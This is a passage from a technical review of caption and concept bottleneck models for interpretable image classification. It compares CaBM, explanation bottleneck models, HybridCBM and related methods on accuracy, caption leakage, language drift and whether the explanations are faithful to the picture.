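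P(match) = σ(e(w) · r(x))

Here w is the description, e(w) is its vector, r(x) is the vector of the picture, and σ is a function that maps the product to a value between 0 and 1. The model solved 70% of the test problems, compared with 64% for the best alternatives, which did not learn through a description. When given the true description instead of its own, it solved 78%.

Later papers cite this as the first language bottleneck, but here the description represents the class, and the fifth picture still enters the last step as a vector. *Improving Few-Shot Image Classification Using Machine- and User-Generated Natural Language Descriptions* (Nishida, Nishida and Nishioka, 2022) includes in its comparison a version that does classify from text alone. The task was to tell five bird species apart after one photograph of each, so guessing would give 20% accuracy. The text-only version reached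 54.0%, and a model that used only the image reached 58.0%. *Shaping Visual Representations with Language for Few-shot Classification* (2019) had already found that such bottlenecks can lower accuracy. It recommended using captions only during training, to shape the image features, and this approach reached 61.2%.

Nishida and colleagues' own model, LIDE, combines the caption with the image features and reached 67.5%. It reached 73.1% with captions written by people, and 58.9% with captions taken at random from the test collection, most of which described a different bird. Because the random captions lowered the score by only 8.6 points, LIDE's predictions evidently depend mostly on the image features. A user who reads LIDE's caption learns something that influenced the prediction, but can't infer the prediction from it.

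### Disaster photographs and better captioners

The early captioners were small, and their captions were often poor. Udo and Koshinaka (2024), in *Reading Is Believing*, asked whether text-only classification would catch up once the captions improved. They used social media photographs of natural disasters for two tasks. One was to name the type of disaster, out of seven classes, and the other was to grade the damage on a three-level scale. Four captioners, none trained on disaster photographs, described the pictures. For each captioner, Udo and Koshinaka trained BERT, a language model that turns text into vectors, to predict the class from the captions.

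| Input to the classifier | Type of disaster | Severity of damage |
|---|---|---|
| Captions from a small recurrent network | 42.4% | 55.1% |
| Captions from BLIP | 70.6% | 72.5% |
| Captions from BLIP-2 | 78.1% | 76.8% |
| Text from CLIP Interrogator | 85.1% | 79.9% |
| The image itself (ViT-Base, the best image classifier) | 84.2% | 79.0% |

The captions for one hurricane photograph show where the differences come from. The small network's caption described a snowboard near a wave, and BERT classified it as "flood". BLIP's caption described an oil rig on a foggy day, which is accurate but leaves out the rough sea, and BERT classified it as "not disaster". BLIP-2's caption mentioned a large wave crashing over the ocean, and BERT classified it correctly.

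The last improvement, from CLIP Interrogator, takes text past the best image classifier but needs more caution. CLIP Interrogator finds prompts that make an image generator produce a similar picture. Judging by its code, it starts with a BLIP caption and adds phrases that CLIP matches to the image, chosen from a fixed list of about 100,000. The hurricane picture got more than a dozen, including "stormy seas" and "towering waves", while other pictures got irrelevant phrases such as "movie poster". This is close to a concept bottleneck with a huge concept set and yes-or-no scores, and random words scored by CLIP can also classify well. Text from BLIP-2, which people would accept as captions, stayed six points behind the best image classifier at identifying the type of disaster.

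The paper also describes no step that removes class names from the captions. A caption such as "a flooded street" nearly states the class. Such captions are fine for building an accurate classifier, but they do little to explain the classification.

Averaging the text and image classifiers' probabilities raised accuracy further with the two better captioners. The two classifiers apparently make different mistakes. But the combined system also uses image features directly, so the caption no longer accounts for its decisions.

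### Caption Bottleneck Models, step by step

*Caption Bottleneck Models* (Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026) applies the text-only design to the datasets researchers usually use to test concept bottleneck models. The system, CaBM, adds measures to keep captions from revealing the class, as well as a way to extract concepts afterwards.

The first step is to write the prompt. A language model receives only the subject of the collection and whether its classes are coarse or fine, and proposes a checklist of attributes such as colour, shape, texture, parts and their arrangement. The resulting prompt, which is the same for every image, asks for descriptions grounded in what the image shows and discourages naming the species or group.

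A frozen vision-language model, Qwen3-VL with 2 billion weights, then writes five captions per image. They differ in temperature, a setting that controls how often the model picks a less likely word. If s is the model's score for a word and T the temperature, then

P(word) ∝ e^(s/T)

Low temperatures give standard descriptions, and the wording becomes more varied as the temperature rises. For example, if two candidate words have scores of 2 and 1, the first has a probability of 81% at a temperature of 0.7 and 66% at 1.5. CaBM uses temperatures of 0.7, 0.9, 1.1, 1.3 and 1.5. For ImageNet, the largest collection, it uses a version of Qwen3-VL with 8 billion weights and only three captions, at temperatures from 0 to 0.6.

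Next, a program replaces class names and group terms in the captions with a neutral phrase such as "the object". The text classifier is RoBERTa, a successor of BERT, with a linear head. Training adjusts the head and most of RoBERTa's weights. Each caption is a separate training example with the label of its image. The program sometimes drops random words from the training captions so that the classifier doesn't depend on any single word.

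At test time, RoBERTa gives class scores for each of the K captions of an image, and CaBM averages them:

s̄ = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_K) / K

Averaging the scores can give a different result from a majority vote. Suppose three captions put the goldfinch ahead of the warbler by 1 point each, and two put the warbler ahead by 2. A vote would choose the goldfinch, but the average favours the warbler by 0.2 points. The explanation for such a prediction has to cover all five captions, which may support different birds.

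The last step finds out which phrases matter. For correctly classified training images, the program uses gradients to propose phrases that might have influenced the classifier. It then tests each one by erasure. If z(t) is the score of the correct class for the caption t, the importance of a phrase p is

Δ(p) = max(0, z(t) − z(t without p))

If the score for "goldfinch" is 6.2 with the full caption and 4.1 without "bright yellow belly", the phrase has an importance of 2.1. Within each class, a clustering algorithm groups phrases with similar vectors. Each group is a concept, named after the phrase nearest the group's centre, and its importance is the sum of the importances of its phrases.

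Erasing a phrase tests the classifier directly, which is better than relying on gradients alone, but the importance formula has weaknesses. It gives zero to any phrase that counts against the class, so the concept list contains only reasons in favour. If a caption mentions yellow three times, erasing one mention may barely lower the score, even if the colour determined the classification. Because importance is summed over captions, a weak phrase that appears in many captions can outrank a strong one that appears in a few.

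### Accuracy on six image collections

The table gives Cagliyan and colleagues' accuracies beside those they took from earlier papers. HybridCBM combines concepts from a language model with others it learns during training.

| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Birds | Food-101 | Flowers-102 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-free CBM | 87.3% | 68.8% | 58.6% | 77.7% | 94.4% | 67.5% |
| LaBo | 87.5% | 68.1% | 66.8% | 82.2% | 96.6% | 72.1% |
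| VLG-CBM | 89.6% | 68.3% | 68.0% | 81.6% | 97.1% | 65.7% |
| HybridCBM | 97.9% | 86.2% | 84.3% | 92.6% | 99.2% | 83.7% |
| CaBM (text only) | 96.4% | 81.1% | 76.9% | 93.7% | 84.2% | 73.9% |

The text-only classifier recognises three quarters of 200 bird species, which is a strong result given how the text-only versions did in few-shot learning. Its accuracy is the highest in the comparison on Food-101 and the lowest on Flowers-102, where it is ten points behind Label-free CBM and fifteen behind HybridCBM.

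Cagliyan and colleagues say only that their design gives up some visual information. For the flowers, the amount of data may also matter. The standard training split has ten photographs per class, so RoBERTa would see about 50 captions for each flower. The other models start from image features that already separate many flowers. The shape of a petal may also be harder to describe in words than the contents of a plate.

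As Cagliyan and colleagues warn, these figures cannot show how much accuracy a caption bottleneck loses. The models use different backbones (the networks that process the image), and this can affect accuracy more than the kind of bottleneck does. VLG-CBM's accuracy on the birds is 68.0% in the table but 75.8% elsewhere in the same paper, with a backbone already trained on these species. Against the higher figure, CaBM's lead shrinks from about nine points to one. HybridCBM and the models of Tapli and colleagues, which reached 86.7% on the birds, use larger and newer backbones than the first three rows. CaBM's captioner has billions of weights and was trained on far more pictures than any of the six collections contains. A fair test of the bottleneck, which this comparison lacks, would train an ordinary head on the captioner's own image features and compare it with the text classifier.

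Cagliyan and colleagues also replaced the language model's list of concepts in VLG-CBM with their extracted phrases. With five effective concepts per class, accuracy on the bird dataset rose from 75.8% to 76.3%, and the gains on the two CIFAR datasets were similar. This is weak evidence for the phrases, because De Santis and colleagues found that VLG-CBM's procedure does about as well on the bird dataset with random words.

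### Rules for training on machine-written text

In a caption bottleneck, people label the images with classes, but a model writes all the text the classifier learns from. This creates pitfalls that are easy to miss.

All captions of an image must be in the same data split because they are nearly identical. If four captions of a goldfinch photo are in the training set and the fifth is in the test set, the classifier can recognise the picture from a detail such as a rusty feeder, and test accuracy will be too high. CaBM therefore splits the data by image.

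The same model should write the captions in training and in use. Tao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Idiosyncrasies in Multimodal Models*, had four models describe the same 10,000 images and trained BERT to tell which model had written a caption. It was right 99.5% of the time, against 25% for guessing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet often commented on the lighting, Gemini 1.5 Pro on the camera angle, and Qwen3-VL on the "central focus". With three of the models, accuracy stayed at 99.4% after the words were shuffled, above 95% after another model paraphrased the captions, and at 92.9% when only keywords remained. So the captions differ largely in what each model mentions.

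An image classifier trained on one model's captions will probably do worse on another's, though Tao and colleagues did not test this. Nishida and colleagues found more direct evidence with LIDE. When they trained its classification on human captions only and tested it on generated ones, accuracy fell from 67.5% to 62.0%, about the same as for a version without any text. Updating the captioner in a caption bottleneck will therefore probably mean captioning the training images again and retraining the classifier. In *TextTeacher*, Nauen, Frolov and colleagues (2026) needed 69 hours on one high-end graphics processor to generate one short caption for each of ImageNet's 1.3 million training images.

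Class names and the names of the groups that the classes belong to must be removed from the descriptions, or the text classifier only has to find a word. A string search catches exact names but can miss misspellings, nicknames and Latin names, as it did in LaBo's list. It can also remove too much. CIFAR-100 has a class for the fruit orange, so replacing every match would delete the colour from the description of a tiger.

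The classifier also inherits the captioner's errors and omissions. As with surrogate labels, consistent errors are the hardest to notice. If the captioner always calls the grey wings of one species brown, the text classifier learns that this species has brown wings, which makes its explanation wrong without reducing its accuracy.

Captions often omit information needed to answer questions about an image. *Read Before You Use* (2026) took 245 cases in which an image contained the answer to a question and replaced the image with a caption. Captions from a version of Qwen3-VL fully contained the answer in 67.3% of cases, and captions from GPT-4o mini did in 60.8%. In one case, the captions described a whiteboard calendar but not which dates someone had crossed out. *CaptionQA* (2025) tested captions with 33,027 multiple-choice questions, about 50 per image, which a language model answered from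 the caption alone. Models that were almost equal on ordinary questions about images did up to 32% worse when their captions replaced the image, so a good score at answering questions is not enough reason to choose a captioner.

Those captioners described the images without being given the question. CaBM's checklist helps because a prompt for bird photographs can list belly colour as a detail to describe every time, but it can't help with differences that the captioner fails to detect. *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks* (2026) still found that general vision-language models struggle with very similar classes and do not surpass models specialised for them.

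### Text about classes and text about images

One way to avoid captioning the training images is to train on sentences about the classes. *LaFTer* (2023) did this with a language model and no labelled images at all. GPT-3 answered requests such as "Describe what a goldfinch looks like", and a program added template sentences of the kind "A photo of a goldfinch". For the 1,000 ImageNet classes this produced about 130,000 sentences, each labelled with its class. CLIP's text encoder u turned every sentence t into a vector, and a linear layer f learned to predict the class from

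f(u(t)/|u(t)| + n)

where n is random noise. The noise keeps the layer from fitting the exact positions of the sentences. This matters because the layer later has to classify vectors it has never seen: those of images. In CLIP's shared space, a boundary between sentences about goldfinches and sentences about warblers should roughly separate their photographs too.

Training took two minutes on one graphics card, and the layer classified 61.9% of the ImageNet test images correctly, the same as CLIP without the layer. The content of the training sentences made only a modest difference. A layer trained on the bare class names reached 58.4%, compared with 60.1% for the templates and 60.5% for GPT-3's descriptions. Most of the knowledge is already in CLIP's embedding space, and the class name is enough to retrieve it. A second stage adjusted CLIP using the layer's own predictions on unlabelled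 images, which raised accuracy to 64.2%.

*LaFTer* trains only on text, but it is not a caption bottleneck. When classifying an image, it feeds the image vector straight into the linear layer and produces no description for a user to read.

Nauen and colleagues' main method uses captions only during training, to improve the features of an ordinary image classifier. In a side test of how much information the captions contain, they encoded one caption per ImageNet picture with a frozen BERT and trained a linear classifier on the vectors. Accuracy was between 52.4% and 53.1%, depending on how they normalised the vectors. They conclude that captions lack the detail needed for accurate recognition.

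CaBM reaches 73.9% on the same collection, so this conclusion seems too broad. Nauen and colleagues' captions came from CoCa, an older captioner, and averaged about 13 words. CaBM uses three longer captions, written to a checklist by a much larger model, and also trains the text encoder. Nobody has changed these one at a time, so we can't say which of them accounts for the 21-point gap. The lower figure shows that short general-purpose captions give a linear layer little information for distinguishing 1,000 classes.

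### Is a caption bottleneck free of leakage?

Cagliyan and colleagues call their design "leakage-free by construction" for three reasons. The text classifier never receives pixels or image features. The captioner is frozen, so training the classifier cannot cause it to encode hidden signals that help the classifier, a risk when the two are trained together. And text consists of discrete words instead of graded scores.

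The second reason is the strongest, because CaBM does not reward the captioner for helping classification. But a captioner can include class information in its captions even without that reward.

A caption's wording could reveal the species. Eight choices between two phrasings could give each of the 200 bird species its own combination. Although nothing leads the captioner to use these choices as a code, they depend on internal features that also reflect the species, and RoBERTa learns any regularity that helps it classify. The experiments of Tao and colleagues show that a text classifier can learn a lot from habits that no reader would notice. But those were the habits of different captioners, and it is unknown whether one captioner also writes differently about different species in this way.

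A more serious possibility is that the captioner recognises the bird and describes what such birds look like. For example, if the checklist includes belly colour, the captioner might recognise the goldfinch whose belly is behind a branch and describe the belly as yellow. If the text classifier then predicts "goldfinch" because of the yellow belly, the explanation is as circular as one based on a concept score that follows the species. It is also leakage by Makonnen and colleagues' definition, provided that the true concepts are those visible in the picture, because the caption contains more information about the species than the visible parts do.

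### Could the captioner write textbook traits?

For this to happen, the captioner must recognise the species, know its traits and let this knowledge override or fill in what it sees.

Recognition used to be the obstacle. Kim and Ji (2024), in *Finer*, found that LLaVA-1.5 named the exact species in 1.6% of photographs from a large wildlife collection and GPT-4V in 18.8%. The models had learned textbook traits but often failed to connect them with the photograph. LLaVA-1.5 was better at naming a species from a written list of its visual traits than from a photograph. Models also listed traits closer to Wikipedia's when given a species' name than when given its picture.

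Newer models recognise more. In *You May Speak Freely* (2025), Qwen-2.5VL, an earlier relative of CaBM's captioner, correctly named 59.9% of the birds and 78.0% of the flowers in free text. A captioner told not to name the bird can therefore often name it.

The best evidence on whether a model's prior knowledge overrides what is in the image comes from counting tests. In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) made 554 pairs of pictures, each pairing an ordinary picture with one that shows an unusual number of some part, such as a parrot with four legs. They asked 16 vision-language models, including three sizes of Qwen3-VL, to count that part. The models averaged 91.6% accuracy on the ordinary pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones, while people reached 98.9% and 97.5%. In 77% of their errors on altered pictures, the models gave the usual number. *Vision Language Models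 are Biased* (2025) had earlier tested five models on animals with one extra leg, and they counted the legs correctly about 2% of the time.

Several details bear on CaBM:

- Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question changed almost nothing. The models recognised the parrot in the picture, so keeping its name out of the prompt did not prevent the error.
- Telling the models that some pictures were altered, and that they should count only what they saw, raised accuracy by 4.3 points, to 53.8%. A prompt that asks for grounded descriptions probably helps a little too.
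- When the alteration had removed a part, the models gave the usual number in about two thirds of cases, compared with 22–36% when it had added one. A part that is out of sight resembles a part that is missing, though a model might treat the two differently.

That result was for counts in artificial pictures, and *When Visual Signals Mislead* (2026) seems to point the other way for colours and materials. It asked models about attributes that were absent from an image and compared their answers with those for a blank grey image, which show what a model expects without visual evidence. The response to the real image explained the false "yes" answers better than this expectation did. Expectation still had some influence for colours, as the words that models favoured without an image also produced more false answers (a correlation of 0.42). For materials, the correlation was close to zero.

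The two results are compatible. A blank image can reveal a model's general expectations, but not those triggered by recognising a goldfinch. Those depend on the real image, so this test would count them as part of the visual signal. Alzahrani and colleagues also trace the usual counts to visual recognition rather than to the words of the question. Still, *When Visual Signals Mislead* is a reminder that a false colour in a caption may simply be a misreading of the picture.

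### What CaBM's checks rule out

Removing class names from the captions prevents the text classifier from reading the answer directly. It does nothing about textbook traits, because the program edits the captions after the captioner writes them. If a caption begins with "An American goldfinch", every later word about the belly and wings depends partly on that name. Removing the name may even hide the problem, because a user who saw it would know to be suspicious of the traits that follow.

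The erasure test shows that a phrase influenced the text classifier, but it does not check whether the phrase is true of the picture. Neither do the tests in which Cagliyan and colleagues add a phrase to the captions and observe the prediction.

They also report a "Semantics" score of 0.92 for their bird concepts, compared with 0.86 for VLG-CBM and 0.46 for HybridCBM. They asked GPT-3.5 whether each phrase goes with its class, without giving it any photographs. The score therefore measures whether the phrases fit the species, and a list copied from a field guide would do very well.

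Cagliyan and colleagues did check some concepts against images. For a few birds, they compared the main phrases of several methods with a photograph and marked those that were wrong or that no picture could show. They used photographs that earlier papers had chosen, which avoided favouring their own method. CaBM's phrases mostly described visible colours, shapes and markings, while LaBo's included the breeding range. This is good evidence that CaBM's concepts are things one can see. But on a clear photograph of a typical bird, the visible traits and the textbook traits are the same, so the check doesn't show which of them the captioner reported. The finding that the same concepts recur across nine pictures of a class doesn't show this either, because we would expect it in both cases.

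The accuracies weakly suggest that the captions contain more than recited knowledge. CaBM classified 76.9% of the birds correctly, 17 points more than Qwen-2.5VL could name. If CaBM's captioner is no better at naming birds, its captions must carry information beyond its correct guesses at the species. Some of that information may be description of what the image shows, and some may come from consistent confusions. If the captioner mistakes most birds of one species for another and recites the wrong traits, RoBERTa can learn to match those traits to the correct species.

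A better test would use pictures that contradict or hide a bird's usual features. Bader and colleagues' images of birds with one changed attribute already exist, and covering the belly in an ordinary photograph is easy. If a blue jay is shown with a yellow crown and the captioner still describes the crown as blue, it is describing the species rather than the picture. Cagliyan and colleagues' experiments include no such pictures, so how often this happens in CaBM is unknown.

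## Fixed and trainable explanation modules

CaBM's captioner stays frozen while the text classifier learns the task, so if the captions leave out the detail that separates two species, training can't correct them. Training the captioner along with the classifier could fix this, but the captioner would then learn to produce whatever text helps classification, which may no longer describe the picture. Designers of models with concept scores also have to choose between freezing and training the module that produces the scores.

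### Which part is frozen

A designer can freeze or train the backbone, the explanation module and the head separately, and methods called "frozen" differ in which parts they freeze. LaBo trains only the head. Label-free CBM freezes the backbone but trains the projection that computes the concept scores. CaBM freezes the captioner, which contains the backbone and the explanation module. It trains all of a text classifier except its word embeddings and two lowest layers.

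What a module learns also depends on the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Label-free CBM's projection learns to match CLIP's scores and then stays fixed while the head learns the classes, so the classification loss can't change what the scores mean. That loss can change what the scores mean in Koh and colleagues' model, which learns concepts and classes jointly.

The table includes three designs described below: the explanation bottleneck model (XBM), from *Explanation Bottleneck Models* (Yamaguchi and Nishida, 2024); HybridCBM, from *Hybrid Concept Bottleneck Models* (Liu, Zhang and Gu, 2025); and CBM-Suite, by Tapli and colleagues.

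| Design | Backbone | Explanation module | Head | Does the classification loss change the explanation module? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CBM, joint training | trained | concept layer, trained | trained | yes |
| Original CBM, concepts first | trained | concept layer, trained on human labels | trained | no |
| LaBo | frozen | CLIP similarity, frozen | trained | no |
| Label-free CBM | frozen | projection, trained on CLIP's scores | trained | no |
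| VLG-CBM | frozen | linear layer, trained on a detector's labels | trained | no |
| CBM-Suite | frozen | small network, trained on a vision-language model's scores | trained, with a teacher | no |
| HybridCBM | frozen | fixed phrases plus learned vectors | trained | yes, the learned vectors |
| CaBM | frozen | captioner, frozen | text classifier, trained | no |
| XBM | trained | text decoder, trained | text classifier, trained | yes |

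A frozen part can still know the classes, as the ResNet-18 already trained on the 200 bird species does.

### How an explanation bottleneck model works

An XBM has an image encoder, a text decoder that writes a sentence from the encoder's features, and a classifier. In the basic version, the encoder and decoder come from the captioner BLIP and the classifier is BERT. All three learn together from images with class labels, without human-written explanations.

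In this version, BERT receives the image features as well as the sentence, so the sentence is not a bottleneck in the sense used here, despite the name. Yamaguchi and Nishida also tested a classifier that reads only the text.

The decoder is hard to train through the classifier because writing a sentence requires picking one word at each position. A tiny change to the decoder's weights usually leaves the same words in place, so the class score doesn't change and the gradient gives no direction for improvement.

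XBMs get around this with the Gumbel-softmax, which replaces the picked word with a blend of words:

blend = softmax((ln p + g) / τ)

Here p lists the decoder's probabilities for all words in its vocabulary, g is a list of random numbers from the Gumbel distribution, and τ is the temperature. The blend changes smoothly with p, so gradients can pass through it to the decoder. Because the random numbers come from the Gumbel distribution, each word's chance of getting the largest share of the blend equals its probability in p.

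Suppose the decoder gives "yellow" a probability of 0.6, "grey" 0.3 and "brown" 0.1, and their random numbers are 0.2, 1.1 and −0.3. At a temperature of 0.1, the shares in the blend are 11% "yellow", 89% "grey" and almost no "brown", which is close to picking "grey". At a temperature of 1 they are 43%, 53% and 4%, and at 10 they are 36%, 36% and 28%.

Yamaguchi and Nishida start at a temperature of 10 and lower it gradually. By their formula, it is still 3.7 after 10,000 training steps, so BERT receives mixtures of many words for much of the training. These mixtures can carry graded information that no sentence contains. At test time, the decoder can't use such mixtures because it writes ordinary words, choosing a sentence with a high overall probability.

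### Explanation distillation

Nothing so far gives the decoder a reason to keep writing English. Yamaguchi and Nishida therefore add a penalty to the loss:

L = −ln P(true class) + λR

where λ sets the strength of the penalty R. Ideally, R would be the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the trained decoder's probabilities p have moved from those of a frozen copy, q:

Σ q(e | x) ln [q(e | x) / p(e | x)]

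The sum runs over every possible sentence e for the image x, which is far too many to compute. Explanation distillation uses a single sentence instead. The frozen copy writes its best description e* of the image, and the penalty is

R = −ln p(e* | x)

or the sum of −ln of the probabilities that the trained decoder gives to the words of e*, one after another. If these are 0.8, 0.9 and 0.5 for a three-word description, the penalty is 1.02. If the decoder has drifted so far that it gives each word only 0.1, the penalty is 6.91. The usual value of λ is 0.1.

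The reference sentence is only what the captioner would have written before training, and it may be wrong or leave out what matters. For a photograph of a yellow-bellied flycatcher, the frozen copy mentioned the fence and the leaves but not the bird's colour. The trained decoder described "a small green and yellow bird", and the penalty discourages this description even though it helps with the classification. If the frozen copy gets a bird's belly colour wrong, the penalty favours the same mistake.

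### Measuring what happens to the text

Yamaguchi and Nishida measured the text in two ways. CLIP-Score compares the sentence with the picture. As Hessel and colleagues defined it in 2021, it is

2.5 · max(0, cos(image vector, text vector))

so a CLIP-Score of 0.79 corresponds to a cosine similarity of about 0.32. Perplexity measures fluency with a language model, in this case OpenAI's early model GPT-2. For a text of n words it is

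exp(−(1/n) Σ ln P(word | earlier words))

If GPT-2 gives every word a probability of 1/100, the perplexity is 100. Lower values mean that the text is more probable under GPT-2. Perplexity is computed from the text alone, without the picture, so a fluent sentence about a different bird can score just as well.

The table compares a frozen BLIP, an XBM without the penalty and an XBM with it. All three classifiers receive both the text and the image features.

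| Images | Captioner | Accuracy | CLIP-Score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | frozen | 68.0% | 0.754 | 174 |
| Birds | trained, no penalty | 61.9% | 0.514 | 431 |
| Birds | trained, with penalty | 81.0% | 0.794 | 167 |
| Aircraft | frozen | 45.2% | 0.682 | 156 |
| Aircraft | trained, no penalty | 70.8% | 0.473 | 323 |
| Aircraft | trained, with penalty | 74.1% | 0.715 | 130 |
| ImageNet | frozen | 56.0% | 0.773 | 200 |
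| ImageNet | trained, no penalty | 66.6% | 0.502 | 517 |
| ImageNet | trained, with penalty | 67.8% | 0.792 | 123 |

Without the penalty, the text degenerates into repetition. The decoder repeated "when" for a picture of a lynx and the digit 2 for the flycatcher. With the penalty, the sentences match the pictures better than the frozen captioner's and are more fluent. Accuracy is also the highest of the three on every collection. It is within four points of an ordinary classifier with the same image encoder on the birds and aircraft, and higher than that classifier's on ImageNet.

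However, we can't attribute most of this gain to the sentences. The frozen version also has a frozen image encoder, while the XBM's encoder learns the task and passes its features directly to the classifier. On the aircraft images, training without the penalty produced 25.6 points of the 28.9-point accuracy gain, even though the text was broken. That part of the gain came from the image features, unless the choice of repeated word worked as a code for the class.

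A weak penalty prevents the collapse. On photographs of cars, increasing λ from 0 to 0.01 raised the CLIP-Score from 0.479 to 0.716. Increasing it further to 1 lowered perplexity from 163 to 127 but reduced accuracy by 1.6 points.

The results on cars also show that text can stay fairly fluent while matching the picture less well. When Yamaguchi and Nishida instead penalised the decoder for moving its weights away from their original values, the perplexity was 159, slightly better than the frozen captioner's 169, but the CLIP-Score fell from 0.609 to 0.506.

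### Drift of meaning

Researchers had already met this problem in systems where one model writes messages for another. In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) studied a model that translated French into English and a second model that translated that English into German. The training rewarded only the German. Because they had human translations in both languages, they could measure how much the intermediate English got worse.

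The scores below are BLEU scores, which measure how many word sequences a translation shares with a human one, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Training | English in the middle | German at the end |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 27.2 | 16.3 |
| First model frozen, second trained | 27.2 | 22.4 |
| Both trained on the German alone | 12.4 | 24.5 |
| Both trained, with a reward for fluent English | 21.6 | 26.9 |
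| Both trained, with rewards for fluency and for matching a picture | 23.7 | 27.9 |

Training both models without any constraint raised the German score by about two points compared with freezing the first model, but more than halved the English score. A reward for fluency reversed much of that drop. But a fluent message can still have the wrong meaning. For example, the models could learn to use a correct English sentence about democracy to convey "2 elephants and 1 lion". Lee and colleagues therefore added a reward for messages that match a photograph of the scene, which improved both scores. They also had to limit message length because the first model tended to repeat the same word, much like the unpenalised XBM.

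Explanation distillation constrains fluency and meaning together because its reference sentence describes the same image. However, it does not separately check whether an explanation is true where it differs from the reference.

A system can also adapt captions to a task while keeping the captioner frozen. The captioner proposes several captions, and a second component picks the most useful one. *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (2020) found that selection preserved meaning best, while fine-tuning the captioner on a reward damaged the structure of its language most. The comparison favours selection somewhat, because the measure of meaning used the frozen captioner's probabilities. Selection also can't add a detail that none of the proposed captions mentions.

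### How much the text carries

The accuracy of an image-plus-text classifier doesn't show how accurate a classifier could be with the text alone, so Yamaguchi and Nishida also trained text-only classifiers. They repeated the experiment with LLaVA-1.5, a much larger vision-language model. To save computing power, they trained small matrices added to LLaVA's language model and left its original weights unchanged.

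| Captioner | ImageNet, text only | ImageNet, text and image | Birds, text only | Birds, text and image | Aircraft, text only | Aircraft, text and image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP, frozen | 10.0% | 56.0% | 5.5% | 68.0% | 4.0% | 45.2% |
| BLIP, trained | 18.3% | 67.8% | 19.5% | 81.0% | 24.4% | 74.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5, frozen | 64.0% | 70.2% | 75.2% | 75.7% | 59.2% | 73.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5, trained | 71.4% | 73.0% | 80.9% | 83.1% | 64.1% | 78.8% |

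With only the text from BLIP, the ImageNet classifier gets 18.3% of the pictures right, compared with 67.8% when it has access to the image. In most cases, therefore, the BLIP sentence could not have led to the prediction, although a user may read it as the reason.

With LLaVA-1.5, adding the image features to the text gains only about two points on ImageNet and the birds, so the text contains nearly everything needed for these datasets. A designer can therefore remove the image features with little loss and get a real bottleneck. The aircraft are an exception, with a gap of almost 15 points, perhaps because aircraft types differ in proportions and small parts that captions rarely describe. Even where the gap is small, a classifier given both the text and the image features may still rely mainly on the features.

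Training the captioner usually helps less when the captioner is stronger. It raised the accuracy of the text-only classifiers on the birds by 14 points with BLIP and 6 with LLaVA, and on the aircraft by 20 and 5 points. On ImageNet the gains were similar, about 8 points with BLIP and 7 with LLaVA. Replacing BLIP with LLaVA added far more than training did. With a frozen LLaVA, the classifier reached 64.0% on ImageNet, compared with 18.3% for a trained BLIP. CaBM, which uses a newer frozen captioner and several captions per image, reaches 73.9%.

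The LLaVA figures need some caution. A frozen captioner should write the same captions whichever classifier is used, yet the reported perplexity on ImageNet is 237 with the text-only classifier and 101 with the other. Yamaguchi and Nishida also describe no step that removes class names, even though text-only training rewards the decoder for writing the bird's name or any word that stands in for it.

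Training also makes the problem of textbook traits worse. The captions for California gulls began to mention a yellow beak, a distinguishing feature of the species. This improves a caption when the beak is visible, but the classification loss rewards the words "yellow beak" for every California gull, including one facing away from the camera. CaBM's frozen captioner might also add details that aren't visible, but its training doesn't reward it for doing so.

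### HybridCBM: learning concepts and naming them afterwards

HybridCBM trains only part of the explanation. GPT-3.5 writes half of its concepts as phrases, and CLIP's text encoder turns them into fixed vectors. The other half are vectors that start with random values and change during training. A concept score is the length of the image vector multiplied by its cosine similarity to the concept's vector. The learned vectors lie in the same space as the phrase vectors, so they can represent properties that GPT-3.5 did not list.

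After training, a small language model translates the learned vectors into words. Liu and colleagues trained this translator beforehand to reverse CLIP's text encoder, using about 1.7 million phrases and 567,000 image-phrase pairs. Like GPT-3.5's own lists, the translations can include things that no picture shows. For a palm warbler, the learned concepts included "yellowish throat" but also "Lays 3-5 eggs".

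The loss adds three terms to the classification loss:

L = L_class + λ₁ L_own + λ₂ L_variety + λ₃ L_match

L_own pulls each learned vector towards the images of one class and, up to a limit, towards the name of that class. L_variety keeps the learned vectors from repeating each other or the fixed phrases. L_match makes the learned vectors, as a group, resemble the fixed ones, so that they stay in the region where CLIP embeds real phrases.

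Liu and colleagues tested the terms on the bird photographs with four measures:

- Purity is the cosine similarity between the average concept vector of a class and the class name.
- Separation is 1 minus the average similarity between the concept vectors of different classes.
- Semantics is the share of phrases that GPT-3.5 accepts as belonging to the class.
- Image relevance is the share of a class's top five phrases that GPT-4o accepts as related to a picture of it.

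| Concepts | Purity | Separation | Semantics | Image relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed phrases | 19.3% | 86.2% | 38.3% | 48.5% |
| Learned, L_class only | 0.1% | 100.0% | 0.01% | 0.05% |
| Learned, with L_own | 71.9% | 76.9% | 30.0% | 34.8% |
| Learned, with L_own and L_variety | 72.0% | 77.1% | 28.9% | 34.1% |
| Learned, with all terms | 39.8% | 80.0% | 32.8% | 46.2% |

With the classification loss alone, the translations were almost entirely meaningless. Accuracy was 84.6%, compared with 84.5% with all loss terms, so the classification loss did not favor meaningful vectors. Random words led to the same finding, though their directions were random rather than learned.

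With the full loss, the learned concepts are almost as relevant to the image as the fixed phrases. That is a fair result, but the fixed phrases are a weak baseline. GPT-4o rejected more than half of them even though it was required to accept any kind of relationship with the picture. High purity is also of doubtful value, because a concept identical to the class name would have the highest possible purity and explain nothing. The learned vectors are closer to the class names than the fixed phrases are, so part of what they add may just restate the class.

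Liu and colleagues tested models with ten concepts per class on ten image collections. Average accuracy was 84.3% when all the concepts were fixed phrases and 87.1% when all were learned vectors. A linear head applied directly to CLIP's features also reached 87.1%. The model came closer to this classifier without a bottleneck as they trained more of the explanation module.

The translation adds another uncertainty, because the reader sees a phrase instead of the vector the classifier uses. A direct test would feed the translated phrase back through CLIP's text encoder, substitute the result for the learned vector and measure the change in accuracy. Liu and colleagues made a related comparison by replacing the learned vectors with captions of training images. Accuracy fell from 88.0% to 81.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 68.4% to 60.7% on CIFAR-100. The captions were not translations of the vectors,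 so these losses are at best a rough guide.

### Comparing concept quality across designs

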